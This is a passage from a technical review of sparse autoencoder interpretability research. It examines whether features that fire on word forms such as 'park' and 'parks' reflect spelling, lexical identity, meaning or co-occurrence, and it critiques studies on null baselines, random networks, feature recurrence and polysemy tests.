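The "follow" feature responds only to forms of one lexeme, as the lexical reading predicts. But all those forms contain the letters "follow", so the spelling reading fits just as well. None of the eight examples includes an irregular verb, which would have been a better test.

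"Triangular", "climber" and "sovereignty" are derived words, so these features respond to more than one lexeme. The "Egyptian" feature covers a wider range of meanings: a country, its people and an adjective. Cotterell and colleagues treat each part of speech as a separate lexeme, and a purely lexical feature in that strict sense would not group these words. Still, every word in these families except "Recreation" starts with the same letters as the top token.

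"Recreation" is the most informative word in the table, because only the association reading of "park" in the background section predicted that the feature would fire on it. "Parking", if it refers to cars, suggests the spelling or lexical reading, but it is also consistent with association. Association is therefore the only one of the four readings consistent with both words. The top token, "Parks", also fits association, since the capitalized plural is the form used in the names of city departments.

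The feature could also be mainly lexical, with some of the word's usual topic mixed in, which is what hedging would produce. A gap of 0.38 means that all other tokens fire at no more than 62 per cent of the strength of "Parks", so the response to "Recreation" could be fairly weak. The published table doesn't include the sentences or each word's activation. It also names only a few of the 20 tokens, so we can't tell whether "playground" or "Parker" was among the rest.

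### Whether context can matter in layer 0

How to interpret "Recreation" depends on where the SAE reads the residual stream. Cho and colleagues describe layer 0 as encoding a token's identity before attention moves information between positions. If the SAE reads the stream at that point, its input contains only the token's embedding and information about its position, so the feature can't depend on whether "Parks and" came before "Recreation". The embedding of "Recreation" must then already point partly in the direction of "Parks", presumably because the model learned both words from similar texts.

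If the SAE reads the stream after the first attention block, a simpler explanation is that the activation at "Recreation" may contain information about "Parks" from two words earlier, which the feature detects. It would then be a feature for "Parks" that fires two words late.

The researchers' comparison of neighbouring layers gives some support to the idea that the SAE reads activations at the earlier point. In GPT-2 small, 86.8 per cent of layer-0 features have no close match in layer 1, but only 16.0 per cent of layer-1 features have no close match in layer 2. The features change much more between the first pair of layers, as would happen if the model were adding context there for the first time. This evidence is indirect, and the SAE's configuration would settle the question.

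If the reading point does come before attention, none of these features can separate two senses of a word. That rules out the strict conceptual interpretation for every feature in the table, although a feature could still group vocabulary entries that tend to have similar meanings. In that case, one could also easily get the full list of words for each feature by multiplying its encoder direction by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which would show where "Parker", "spark" and "playground" rank.

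### What the selection builds in

The survey can't show how often SAEs group word forms, because it selected features by a purity measure that already counts forms such as "follow" and "followed" as the same word. The 364 features therefore include some that respond to a single form and some that respond to a whole family of forms, in unknown proportions. Recalculating purity with each form counted separately would show how many are cross-form features.

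The gap ratio has the opposite bias. It doesn't merge forms, so a feature that fires equally strongly on "triangle" and "triangles" can have a gap of 0 and fail. The root-only features in the toy calculation would all fail for this reason. The survey could miss the clearest cross-form features and keep those that fire much more strongly on one form, which may be why every example in the table does so.

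The gap threshold of 0.3 is also less strict than Cho and colleagues suggest. They compared it with a null model in which chance divides the total activation among 20 tokens, and the 99th percentile of the gap under this model was 0.77. They call 0.3 conservative because it is well below 0.77, but that makes it easy to pass by chance, and a conservative threshold would be above 0.77.

The simplest version of such a null makes every division of the total equally likely. The chance that a random list has a gap of at least $g$ is then

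$$P(\text{gap} \geq g) = \prod_{j=2}^{20} \frac{j}{j + g/(1-g)}$$

For $g = 0.3$ this is about 0.35, so roughly a third of random lists would pass. The 99th percentile in this version is about 0.68. The researchers' figure of 0.77 implies a more uneven null, under which even more random lists would probably pass. Their selection may still be strict overall, but only because of purity and the whole-word rule.

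Two other results suggest that the selected features are special. For 64 per cent of them, the auto-interpretation label contains the top token, compared with 8 per cent for other features. Deleting a single-token feature also usually lowers the model's score for that token. These results support a link between the feature and a word, but they don't show whether that link depends on spelling, the lexeme or the meaning.

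### Words a feature reads and words it promotes

Liu and Deng surveyed features without using any text at all. They worked from the weights of the SAE and the language model, and calculated two lists of scores for each feature. Write $e$ for its encoder direction and $d$ for its decoder direction:

$$\ell_{\text{in}} = e\,W_E^{\top}, \qquad \ell_{\text{out}} = \text{Norm}(d)\,W_U$$

$W_E$ is the table of token embeddings. The model uses $W_U$, the unembedding table, to turn its final activation into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. $\text{Norm}$ rescales the activation just before that step. A high value in $\ell_{\text{in}}$ means the token's embedding tends to make the feature fire. A high value in $\ell_{\text{out}}$ means the feature, once active, makes the model more likely to produce that token next.

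The words a feature fires on can differ from the words it promotes. For example, a feature might fire on "isosceles" and promote "triangle" and "triangles". It isn't a cross-form feature, because it doesn't fire on either form of "triangle", but someone who saw only the words it promotes could easily mistake it for one.

How much the distinction matters depends on the model and the SAE. In the SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between a feature's encoder and decoder directions averages about 0.8 in most layers and about 0.55 in the early ones. It is much lower throughout the SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-2 small, Cho and colleagues found that 89 per cent of their single-token features promote the token they fire on most strongly, compared with 12 per cent of other features. This result is not independent of the match with embeddings, because GPT-2 uses the same table to read and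 predict tokens.

To decide which features are "semantic", Liu and Deng applied three measures to each list. One is the average similarity in spelling between the ten highest-scoring tokens. For two tokens $s$ and $t$, it is

$$1 - \frac{\text{edits}(s, t)}{\max(|s|, |t|)}$$

where $\text{edits}$ is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one token into the other, and $|s|$ is the length of $s$. Another measure is the average cosine similarity between the ten tokens' embeddings. The last is the entropy of the top 100 scores, which is low when a few tokens stand out. A feature has to do well on all three.

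The spelling measure rates "trust" and its opposite, "distrust", as much more alike than "ice" and "freezing", which are both about cold. Turning "trust" into "distrust" takes three edits, and the longer word has eight letters, so the pair scores 0.625. Turning "ice" into "freezing" takes seven edits, so that pair scores 0.125.

For the output lists, an average of 24.0 per cent of features passed in Gemma 2 2B and 25.6 per cent in Gemma 2 9B. The researchers set the cutoff for each of the three measures at its median in a layer two thirds of the way up the model, so these figures don't estimate how many features have a meaning. With those cutoffs, 12.5 per cent of that layer's features would pass if the measures were independent, and 50 per cent would pass if they ranked the features identically. When the researchers varied the cutoffs between the 25th and 75th percentiles, the average for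 Gemma 2 2B ranged from 50.4 to 9.9 per cent.

The pattern across layers is more robust, since it kept much the same shape when the cutoffs changed. In both Gemma models, the pass rate for output lists is high in the first layers, falls in the middle and rises again towards the end. Llama 3.1 8B has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, and its features show a clearer split between input and output lists. Many early features have a coherent input list, but very few do after the first third of the model. Almost no early features have a coherent output list, but over half do by the final layer. A survey of word forms in Llama would therefore find different features depending on which lists it used.

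### What passes as semantic

The published sample comes from layer 27 of Gemma 2 9B. It shows output lists of features that passed all three tests, chosen at random from those that did:

| Some of the promoted tokens | Spelling similarity | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|
| freezer, ice, chilled, cold, frozen, freezing | 0.315 | 0.424 |
| trusted, Trust, distrust, mistrust | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Ex, ex, EX, exh, EXC, eks | 0.330 | 0.480 |

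The "freezer" list includes "freezing" and "frozen", which are forms of "freeze", but also "ice", "chilled" and "cold", which share neither a root nor much spelling with them. Meaning explains this list better than spelling does. The words also often occur together, so association remains a possible explanation, and the list doesn't show which words make the feature fire.

The "trusted" list from the background section mixes a word with its opposites, though they arguably all belong to the same topic. The entries in the "Ex" list have no apparent meaning in common, yet this feature also counts as semantic. "Exh" and "EXC" look like the beginnings of words, perhaps "exhibit" and "exceed", and "eks" sounds like the others.

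The "Ex" feature, which responds to word fragments, scores slightly higher on both similarity measures than the "freezer" feature, which responds to words about cold. This is true even of embedding similarity, which Liu and Deng intended to reflect how the model itself groups words. So no threshold on these two measures could accept the "freezer" list and reject the "Ex" list.

The researchers checked their classification against a language model, Llama 3 70B. They showed it the top five tokens of each feature and asked whether these expressed one coherent meaning. Its answers agreed well with the classification, with an average kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But the check included only features that passed all three tests or failed all three. The model also had no option for tokens that share a word or a spelling but not a meaning, so its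 answers could confirm that a list was coherent but not explain why.

### One pattern, two names

Cho and colleagues interpret lists of word forms in the opposite way from Liu and Deng. Cho and colleagues conclude that their features work as "lexical identity detectors" and compare them to grandmother cells, hypothetical brain cells that each respond to one person or thing. Liu and Deng treat similar spelling as a sign that the tokens are "lexical variants of the same underlying concept". A feature that fires on and promotes "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular" could count as a word detector in the first survey and as a semantic feature in the second.

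The two groups disagree about what it means for several forms to appear together, not about the data, and each builds its assumption into its measures. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an abstract that appears to describe an earlier stage of Cho and colleagues' work, adds to the confusion. It calls features that fire on one vocabulary item and its variants the extreme case of monosemanticity, which literally means having a single meaning. But a feature that responds to only one word can still cover several meanings, as "park" shows, and a feature for one meaning can respond to several words.

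Liu and Deng give "http", "HTTP" and "https" as their example of lexical variants. The example works because these strings mean almost the same thing, unlike "parks" and "parking". For a family such as "follow", "follows" and "followed", spelling, word and meaning all change together, so a list of tokens gives no reason to prefer one interpretation over another.

### A blinded count of concepts

Wang and colleagues tried to separate surface patterns from concepts by comparing ordinary SAEs with a new kind that covers longer stretches of text. Their Mean-Chunk SAE averages the activations over a chunk of 32 to 512 tokens and reconstructs that average. A related design, Cross-Chunk, uses one chunk's average to predict that of a neighbouring chunk in the same document, which favours information the two chunks share. They trained all the SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, using the same billion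 tokens of text.

They then drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE. For each one, they gave a language model ten texts from different documents on which the feature fires strongly, without revealing which SAE the feature came from. The model labeled the feature "surface" if a single rule about form, with no need for context, explained at least eight of the texts, and "concept" if one coherent meaning or function was the best explanation for at least six. If neither a surface rule nor a concept covered six texts, the model labeled the feature as having no reusable explanation.

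Under the instructions, exact tokens, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, local syntax and spellings in computer code count as surface patterns. Related words may recur in the texts of a concept feature, but the feature fails if a surface rule is enough to explain the pattern. This test is stricter than asking whether a list of words is coherent. The "Ex" feature would probably fail if it fired on the same fragments that it promotes, and a feature for "Manhattan" would fail because "Manhattan" is a name.

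In the ordinary SAE, 17.2 per cent of the features counted as concepts, compared with 34.8 per cent in the Mean-Chunk SAE. With 1,000 features each, the 95 per cent intervals are about 15 to 20 per cent and 32 to 38 per cent respectively, so sampling error can't explain the difference. Another SAE that reads single tokens, but is trained to activate similar features on neighbouring tokens, scored 16.8 per cent.

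The difference may arise because the Mean-Chunk SAE learned fewer features that respond to forms of a particular word. If "triangle" appears once in a chunk of 128 tokens, its activation makes up less than 1 per cent of the average that the SAE receives. A feature for that word then does little to reduce the SAE's error, while features for topics or styles do more. The difference therefore doesn't show that longer chunks turn word features into concept features.

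The rule also doesn't settle how to classify a typical cross-form feature. If all ten texts contain "triangle", "triangles" or "triangular", the judge could reasonably answer "surface", because some form of the word appears in every text, or "concept", because every text concerns a geometric shape. The instructions mention exact tokens but not inflected forms, so the 17.2 per cent may include some features like this and exclude others. The remaining 82.8 per cent are not all word features, because they include features for which the judge found no explanation.

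The 17.2 per cent figure probably overstates the support for the conceptual reading. The judge saw only texts on which a feature fires, never texts that express the same idea in other words without activating it. A feature that fires only when the word "triangle" is present could be judged conceptual because its ten texts were all about geometry. Wang and colleagues recognised this problem for reasoning features and tested them on passages without the usual cue words, but they did not test the features in the census this way.

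## Comparison with chance, untrained networks and other training runs

A feature that fires on "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular" looks unlikely to be a coincidence. To check, researchers need a null comparison, which shows how often the same pattern would appear if the explanation they favour were false. The choice of null matters a lot because the forms of a word share letters as well as a root, often have similar embeddings, and appear in the same documents.

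### What a null has to match

The simplest null is a set of random words from the vocabulary. It is the easiest to beat because random words rarely share a root or anything else. A feature that groups "triangle" with "triangles" will beat this null whichever of the four readings is right.

A more useful null consists of word pairs that resemble the real pairs in one respect but have no root in common:

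| What the null matches | Example pair | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling overlap | teach, beach | The feature detects letters or word pieces |
| Frequency | two words as common as "triangle" and "triangles" | Rarer tokens tend to share features |
| Embedding similarity | park, playground | Any two similar activations end up in one feature |
| Shared documents | parks, recreation | The feature groups words that occur together |

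One could use such a null by calculating what share of the features that fire on "parks" also fire on "park", then averaging this share over many pairs of forms. Suppose the average were 40 per cent for forms of one word, 1 per cent for random pairs, and 38 per cent for pairs with different roots but equally similar embeddings. Forms of one word would then share far more features than random pairs, but only 2 percentage points more than the matched pairs, so similar embeddings could account for nearly all of the grouping.

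No single pair of words matches on all four properties. "Teach" and "beach" match on spelling, but not on meaning and probably not on frequency. A full analysis would need several null comparisons, or a statistical model that includes all four.

### Words that share documents

The last row of the table needs a measure of how often two words occur together. A common one is lift, the joint frequency of two words divided by the product of their separate frequencies:

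$$\text{lift}(a, b) = \frac{P(a, b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

Here $P(a)$ is the share of documents that contain word $a$, and $P(a, b)$ is the share that contain both $a$ and $b$. A lift of 1 means the words occur together as often as they would by chance.

In an invented collection of one million documents, "parks" appears in 10,000, "recreation" in 5,000 and "park" in 40,000. By chance alone, "parks" and "recreation" would appear together in 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.005 = 50 documents. If they actually appear together in 2,000, their lift is 2,000 / 50 = 40.

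| Pair | Shared documents | Expected by chance | Lift | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| parks, recreation | 2,000 | 50 | 40 | 0.28 |
| parks, park | 6,000 | 400 | 15 | 0.29 |

In this example, "parks" has a much higher lift with "recreation" than with "park", so a feature that groups words by lift would put "recreation" ahead of "park". But lift can't exceed 1 divided by the frequency of the more common word, which allows higher values for pairs of rare words. The maximum is 100 for "parks" and "recreation" and 25 for "parks" and "park". The phi coefficient in the last column, which is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables, is about the same for both pairs. A null that matches pairs on lift could therefore give a different answer from one that matches them on phi.

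The same documents allow a more direct test. Of the 5,000 documents with "recreation", 3,000 don't contain "parks". If a feature fires on "recreation" only in the other 2,000, it is probably responding to information about "parks" that attention has copied from elsewhere in the text. If it fires just as strongly in the 3,000, the activation at "recreation" shares a direction with the activation at "parks" even when "parks" is absent from the document. The test should also run the other way, on the 8,000 documents with "parks" but not "recreation".

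Some of the 3,000 documents will still be about city services, so a feature for that topic could pass. Running the model on "recreation" alone would rule this out. The test separates an effect of the current text from a lasting shared direction, but it doesn't explain where that direction came from. The model may have learned it because the two words occurred together so often in its training data.

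Forms of one word need this check too. A document with "parks" often also contains "park", so a feature might fire on the plural because the singular appeared earlier.

### Do features that fire together lie close together?

In a related earlier study, *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) examined a whole SAE dictionary of about 16,000 features from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They divided 50,000 documents into blocks of 256 tokens and grouped the features by how often they fired in the same blocks, without using their decoder directions. They then tested whether features in the same group also had similar directions.

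Features that fired together also tended to point in similar directions. One such group fired mostly on computer code and mathematics. Of the five measures of co-occurrence that the researchers tried, the phi coefficient matched the directions best. The match was 954 standard deviations above the level they found after shuffling the group labels, and 74 above the level they found after replacing the decoder directions with random ones.

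These figures measure confidence that some link exists, not how strong it is. Both nulls are easy to beat because shuffled labels and random directions destroy every relation between features at once, including any that come from spelling or meaning. The result does show that co-occurrence can't be ignored. Separate features for "triangle" and "triangles" may have similar decoder directions, but so may features for "parks" and "recreation", which often appear together, so the comparison needs a null with equal co-occurrence.

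The link between closeness and firing together was weaker in layer 0, where many features respond to one token. Li and colleagues took the differences between the activations of paired words in that layer and found that the direction along which these differences varied most mainly reflected the length of the words' last tokens. Since "parks" is longer than "park", and "walked" is longer than "walk", a direction in an early layer that seems to mark an inflection could partly mark length. A null for early layers should therefore also match word length.

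### SAEs trained on random networks

Chance can also mean a network that has learned nothing. An SAE's features depend on the text as well as on the language model, and even a random network passes on some of the text's structure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, measured how much of an SAE's apparent success survives without a trained model. They used the Pythia models, a public series with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on five versions of each:

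| Version | Embeddings | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random |
| Fully randomised | random | random |
| Step 0 | as they were before training | as they were before training |
| Control | a new random vector each time a token occurs | trained |

For the two randomised versions, they drew new weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. They sampled 100 features from each SAE and had a language model write a label for each. To score a label, they marked some tokens in a set of passages and asked the language model to judge, from the label, whether the marked tokens activate the feature. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score 0.5.

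In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained version had a clearer lead in the smallest models. The random versions have no useful knowledge of language, but each token always enters the network as the same vector, so an SAE can find features that fire on that token. The control shows that the random versions need this consistency to score well. In layer 24 of the fully randomised 6.9-billion-parameter model, one feature fires on "vegetables" and scores 0.96. The two features the researchers show from the same layer of the trained model score 0.70 and 0.80.

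To capture a difference that these scores miss, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_t$ is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

Entropy is 0 when the feature fires on a single token, and it grows as the activity spreads across more tokens. It rose from layer to layer in the trained models, but in the random ones it was generally lower and did not rise with depth. Only the trained models had features with both high entropy and a high score, such as one in layer 20 that fires on parts of surnames, including those of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman.

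The researchers describe entropy as a rough, indirect sign of abstractness. It is particularly rough for word forms. A feature that fires equally on "follow", "follows", "followed" and "following" has an entropy of $\log 4$, and so does one that fires equally on "sofa", "couch", "settee" and "divan". The second group is much better evidence of a concept, but the entropy is the same because the calculation ignores how similar the tokens are to each other.

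### What random networks imply for word forms

Whether a randomised model keeps its trained embeddings matters most for cross-form features. In a fully randomised model, "park" and "parks" have unrelated random embeddings. If each word is a single token, nothing in the network connects them, so an SAE is no more likely to group them than to group "park" and "helmet".

If the embeddings are kept, the two words start out similar, and random weights need not destroy the similarity. Suppose the embedding of "parks" is the sum of a root part $r$ and a plural part $s$. Multiplying it by any table of weights $W$ gives

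$$W(r + s) = Wr + Ws$$

so the result is still a root part plus a plural part, and "park" still shares the first. Heap and colleagues use the same argument to explain why random networks might preserve the structure of their input. Real networks also contain steps that aren't simple multiplications, but in a small simulation the structure survived those too.

One could count the cross-form features in each version, using only forms that are whole tokens. The count in the fully randomised version would show how many arise by chance. Any increase in the version with trained embeddings would come from the embedding table, and any further increase in the trained model would come from its later layers. Heap and colleagues report no such count, and no other published study appears to have made one.

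Their sample features do show why the count should leave out split words. One feature from a randomised network with trained embeddings fires in "undaunted", "vaunted", "headhunted" and "Haunted". All four end in the same piece, "unted", though they could be mistaken for a group of past participles. Another feature, from a fully randomised network, fires on the piece "duct" in "abducted" and "conducted". These verbs share a Latin root, so the feature could be mistaken for one that links related words, although the network has learned nothing about either verb.

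Trained models have such features too. One in layer 0 of the trained model fires on "intim", the first piece of "intimidation" and "intimated". Another, in layer 4, fires in both "slaughtered" and the Irish name "Slaughtneil", as expected if it responds to spelling.

Feature labels for random networks can also sound conceptual. In the step 0 model, one feature's label describes words for things that are "below, beneath, or foundational", and the label scores 0.82. But at least four of the passages shown for that feature contain "Gutters" or the surname "Gutierrez", and the only obvious link between those words is the piece "Gut".

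### SAEs with random directions

Researchers can randomise part of the SAE instead of the language model. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first trained four types of SAE on artificial activations generated from 3,200 known directions, with an average of 20 present at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, every type explained 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. But three of the four recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Almost all the recovered directions were among the most common.

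If real models behave similarly, features for rare words are the least trustworthy. But the simulation made each direction occur independently, whereas a root and its inflections always occur together, so it can't show how well an SAE would recover a root.

The researchers then trained SAEs on real activations, mainly from Gemma 2 2B, but kept part of each SAE at or near its random starting values. The *frozen decoder* version can learn when each feature fires but not which direction it adds to the reconstruction. The *soft-frozen decoder* version lets each decoder direction move, as long as its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stays at least 0.8. The *frozen encoder* version fixes the direction that determines when a feature fires, and learns only the threshold and the decoder.

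For one common type of SAE, at layer 12, the results were:

| Version | Variance explained | Finding a concept with one feature | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

On the concept test, guessing scores 0.50. The labels of the soft-frozen version scored 0.88, against 0.90 for the fully trained one.

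Fully trained SAEs did significantly better than the baselines in 41 of 60 comparisons on the last two measures, and in all 30 on variance explained, across all the models and layers tested. Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore a little too strong. They take the best baseline for each measure, and no single one does well on all of them. Still, the gaps are small considering how much of the baseline SAEs is random, so a good score on these tests is weak evidence that a feature's direction is meaningful.

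The soft-frozen version is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of up to $\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$ to another direction at right angles to it, so training can still change it considerably. But raising the minimum similarity from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the 0.6 to about 0.3, lowered the concept score only from 0.66 to 0.64, so this remaining freedom doesn't explain most of the result.

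Of the three baselines, only the one with a frozen encoder bears directly on which words a feature groups, because what a feature fires on depends on the encoder. Both decoder baselines train the encoder as usual, so an SAE with a frozen decoder can still learn to fire on "triangle" and "triangles" together. When the researchers froze the encoder, labels did much worse, with only about 30 per cent of features scoring above 0.7.

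Even a random encoder should produce some cross-form features. If random directions have a threshold so high that only one in 1,000 fires on any given word, a direction that fires on "triangle" still has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of firing on a word whose activation is at right angles to that of "triangle". But if the activations for "triangle" and "triangles" are equally long and have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the chance that it also fires on "triangles" is about 1 in 4. The direction responds to both forms without any training because the language model already represents them similarly. An SAE with a frozen encoder would therefore make a good null for a count of cross-form features, but Korznikov and colleagues did not report such a count.

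The paper responds to one objection, that an SAE may represent a concept with a group of features instead of a single one. With five features allowed per concept, the trained SAEs still led the best baseline by only 3 to 8 per cent. The paper presents its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as proof that SAEs find nothing real.

### Does the same feature come back?

Training an SAE starts from random weights, so a grouping might also be an accident of those weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize total similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched it to the same partner,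 each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 32,768 features each, trained on Pythia 160M, shared only 42 per cent of their features. SAEs with about 131,000 features, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30 per cent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Wider SAEs shared fewer features, and longer training increased the overlap. An older type of SAE, which penalises the size of the activations instead of capping the number of active features, gave more consistent results. The features that fired least often were the least likely to recur. A feature for a moderately rare word such as "triangle" might therefore fail to recur just because the word is uncommon.

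Features that don't recur can still make sense. One that appeared in only one of two SAEs fired on "the" and other common words in legal language, and its label scored 0.91. Another feature, for adverbs of frequency such as "often" and "sometimes", recurred almost exactly. These adverbs have little spelling in common, so a feature can be stable even when it groups more than the forms of a single word.

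If SAEs trained from different starting weights repeatedly grouped "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular", the grouping would be unlikely to result from those weights alone. The words could still be grouped by spelling, meaning or association, because the activations contain information about all three in every run. A grouping that appeared in only some runs could still be meaningful, because another SAE might represent the same words with different features.

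Paulo and Belrose's matching rule is too loose to show that a grouping has recurred across training runs. In the toy calculation from the theory section, a feature for all four forms of a root has a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to a feature for only one of them. If one run produced the first feature and another run produced the second, the rule could count them as the same feature, even though only the first groups several forms. A proper test would compare the words that activate each feature.

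Recurrence also means little if the runs aren't independent. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. If similar features for "triangle" appeared in neighbouring layers of that collection, the shared seed could be part of the reason.

The amount of training data also affects recurrence. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small amounts of text with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of features strictly matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Yet the SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not show that an SAE has learned a stable set of features.

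Ghosh and colleagues cite two other studies of how far separately trained SAEs agree. Lan and colleagues found that the features of different SAEs span similar spaces even when the individual features differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie within small subspaces that do recur across runs. If so, the forms of "triangle" might occupy the same few dimensions in every run, even if one SAE uses a single feature for all of them and another uses one feature per form. To test this, researchers would need to compare the whole set of features that fire on any of the forms, instead of looking for one feature's exact counterpart.

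## Controlled experiments: changing the meaning or the wording

A word and its meaning usually appear together in a feature's top passages, so those passages rarely show which one the feature responds to. Researchers can separate the two with controlled tests. A changed-meaning test uses the same word in another sense, for example by running a "park" feature on "We parked the car". A changed-wording test keeps the meaning but replaces the word, as in "the public garden by the river". A lexical feature should fire on the first example but not the second, and a conceptual feature should do the reverse.

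### Scoring a "park" feature

Suppose a researcher collects 200 sentences, 100 of them about green public spaces, and records which ones a feature fires on. Precision is the share of the sentences it fires on that are about green spaces. Recall is the share of the 100 green-space sentences that it fires on. The counts below are invented, and each column shows what we would expect if one reading were entirely correct.

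| Sentences | Number | Spelling | Lexical | Conceptual | Association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "park", "parks" (green spaces) | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| green spaces in other words | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| "parked", "parking" (cars) | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Parker" (surname) | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "recreation", no green space | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Precision | | 0.46 | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
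| Recall | | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The association column assumes that half of the sentences in other words contain something that often appears near "park", such as "playground".

A real feature could also respond to one sense of one word, firing on "park" only when it means a green space. Its precision would be 1.00 and its recall 0.60. It would pass every changed-meaning test, yet it would never fire when other words express the concept. So a changed-meaning test can count against a purely lexical reading, but it can't establish the conceptual reading.

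Precision and recall both depend on the mix of sentences. With 5 sentences about parking cars instead of 50, the lexical feature's precision would be 60/65, or 0.92. With 5 sentences that describe a park without using the word, instead of 40, its recall would also be 0.92. A word detector would therefore look like a concept detector in ordinary text where people nearly always call a park a "park" and seldom mention parking. Reporting scores separately for each group of sentences is safer than giving a single total.

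### Same word, different meaning

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* introduced PS-Eval, which applies the changed-meaning test to whole SAEs. Its 1,112 sentence pairs come from an older dataset, Word-in-Context. The sentences in each pair share a target word, which has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. One of the different-meaning pairs uses "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in another about the gap between someone's teeth.

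The researchers ran GPT-2 small on each sentence, passed the activation at the target word through an SAE, and noted which feature had the highest value. They then sorted the pairs into four groups:

| | Same meaning | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Same top feature | true positive | false positive |
| Different top features | false negative | true negative |

Recall is now the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top feature. Specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top features. Accuracy is the share of all pairs that are true positives or true negatives. The F1 score combines recall with precision, which is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning.

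The definitions allow us to work out what some simple dictionaries would score:

| Dictionary | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per word, whatever it means | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| A random top feature every time | about 0 | about 1.00 | 0.50 | about 0 |
| Separates meanings fairly well | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The researchers warn that a random SAE gets the best possible specificity, and they recommend accuracy or F1 as safer measures. But a dictionary that ignores meaning altogether gets an F1 of 0.67, slightly higher than one that separates meanings fairly well. Of the four measures, only accuracy is low for both this dictionary and the random SAE.

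Of the three types of SAE compared, ReLU SAEs, which penalize the size of the feature values, had the highest F1. JumpReLU SAEs, which discard values below a threshold, came second, and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of features, came last. This ranking is hard to interpret because it could reflect how well each type separates meanings or how consistently its top feature follows the word.

Specificity improved from about the sixth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers onward, which is consistent with the model working out a word's meaning gradually from its context. However, the deeper SAEs also reconstructed activations less accurately and had more active features, so their top feature may have varied more for reasons unrelated to meaning. Recall for each layer would help to rule this out. The same doubt applies to the comparison within layer 4, where an SAE trained on the attention block's output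 had much higher specificity than SAEs trained on the residual stream or the MLP output, but a lower F1.

The result for width is more reliable because it is based on accuracy, which rose as the SAE got wider and then levelled off at about 64 features per number in the activation, or roughly 49,000 features. This fits the "transform" example from the theory section.

PS-Eval counts two different top features as a success even if neither represents a meaning. The researchers looked at which tokens the top features promote. For "space", the tokens match the two meanings well: one feature promotes "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity", and the other promotes "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". For "ball" in the sense of a formal dance, the top feature promotes "oons", "istics", "oon" and "park". These complete "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon" and "ballpark", so the feature seems to respond to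 "ball" as the start of a longer word. This explanation is simpler than the researchers' own, which links "park" to social gatherings. The pair still counts as correctly separated because the sporting sense has a different top feature, which promotes "handler" and "player".

The researchers note that the top feature may reflect something other than the target word's meaning. For a known cross-form feature, it would be better to record that feature's value in both sentences. A "park" feature could fire strongly both in a sentence about green spaces and in one about parking cars without being the top feature in either.

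PS-Eval also includes only target words that are a single token in GPT-2 small. This avoids having to choose which token to read when a word is split, but it leaves out many of the rarer words and longer derived forms. By default, the researchers trained their SAEs on Word-in-Context sentences, so the scores may not carry over to public SAEs trained on general text. They also didn't set out to vary the form of the word. A version of the test for cross-form features would pair "parks" in a sentence about green spaces with "parked" in one about cars.

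### Words without the meaning

Words that usually signal reasoning can also appear in text without it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used this to test features that other researchers' methods would label as "reasoning" features. They inserted a few of the tokens that activate each feature most strongly into text that contained no reasoning and checked whether the feature fired.

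They had a theoretical reason to expect that it would. In their simplified model, the activation on a reasoning text is

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

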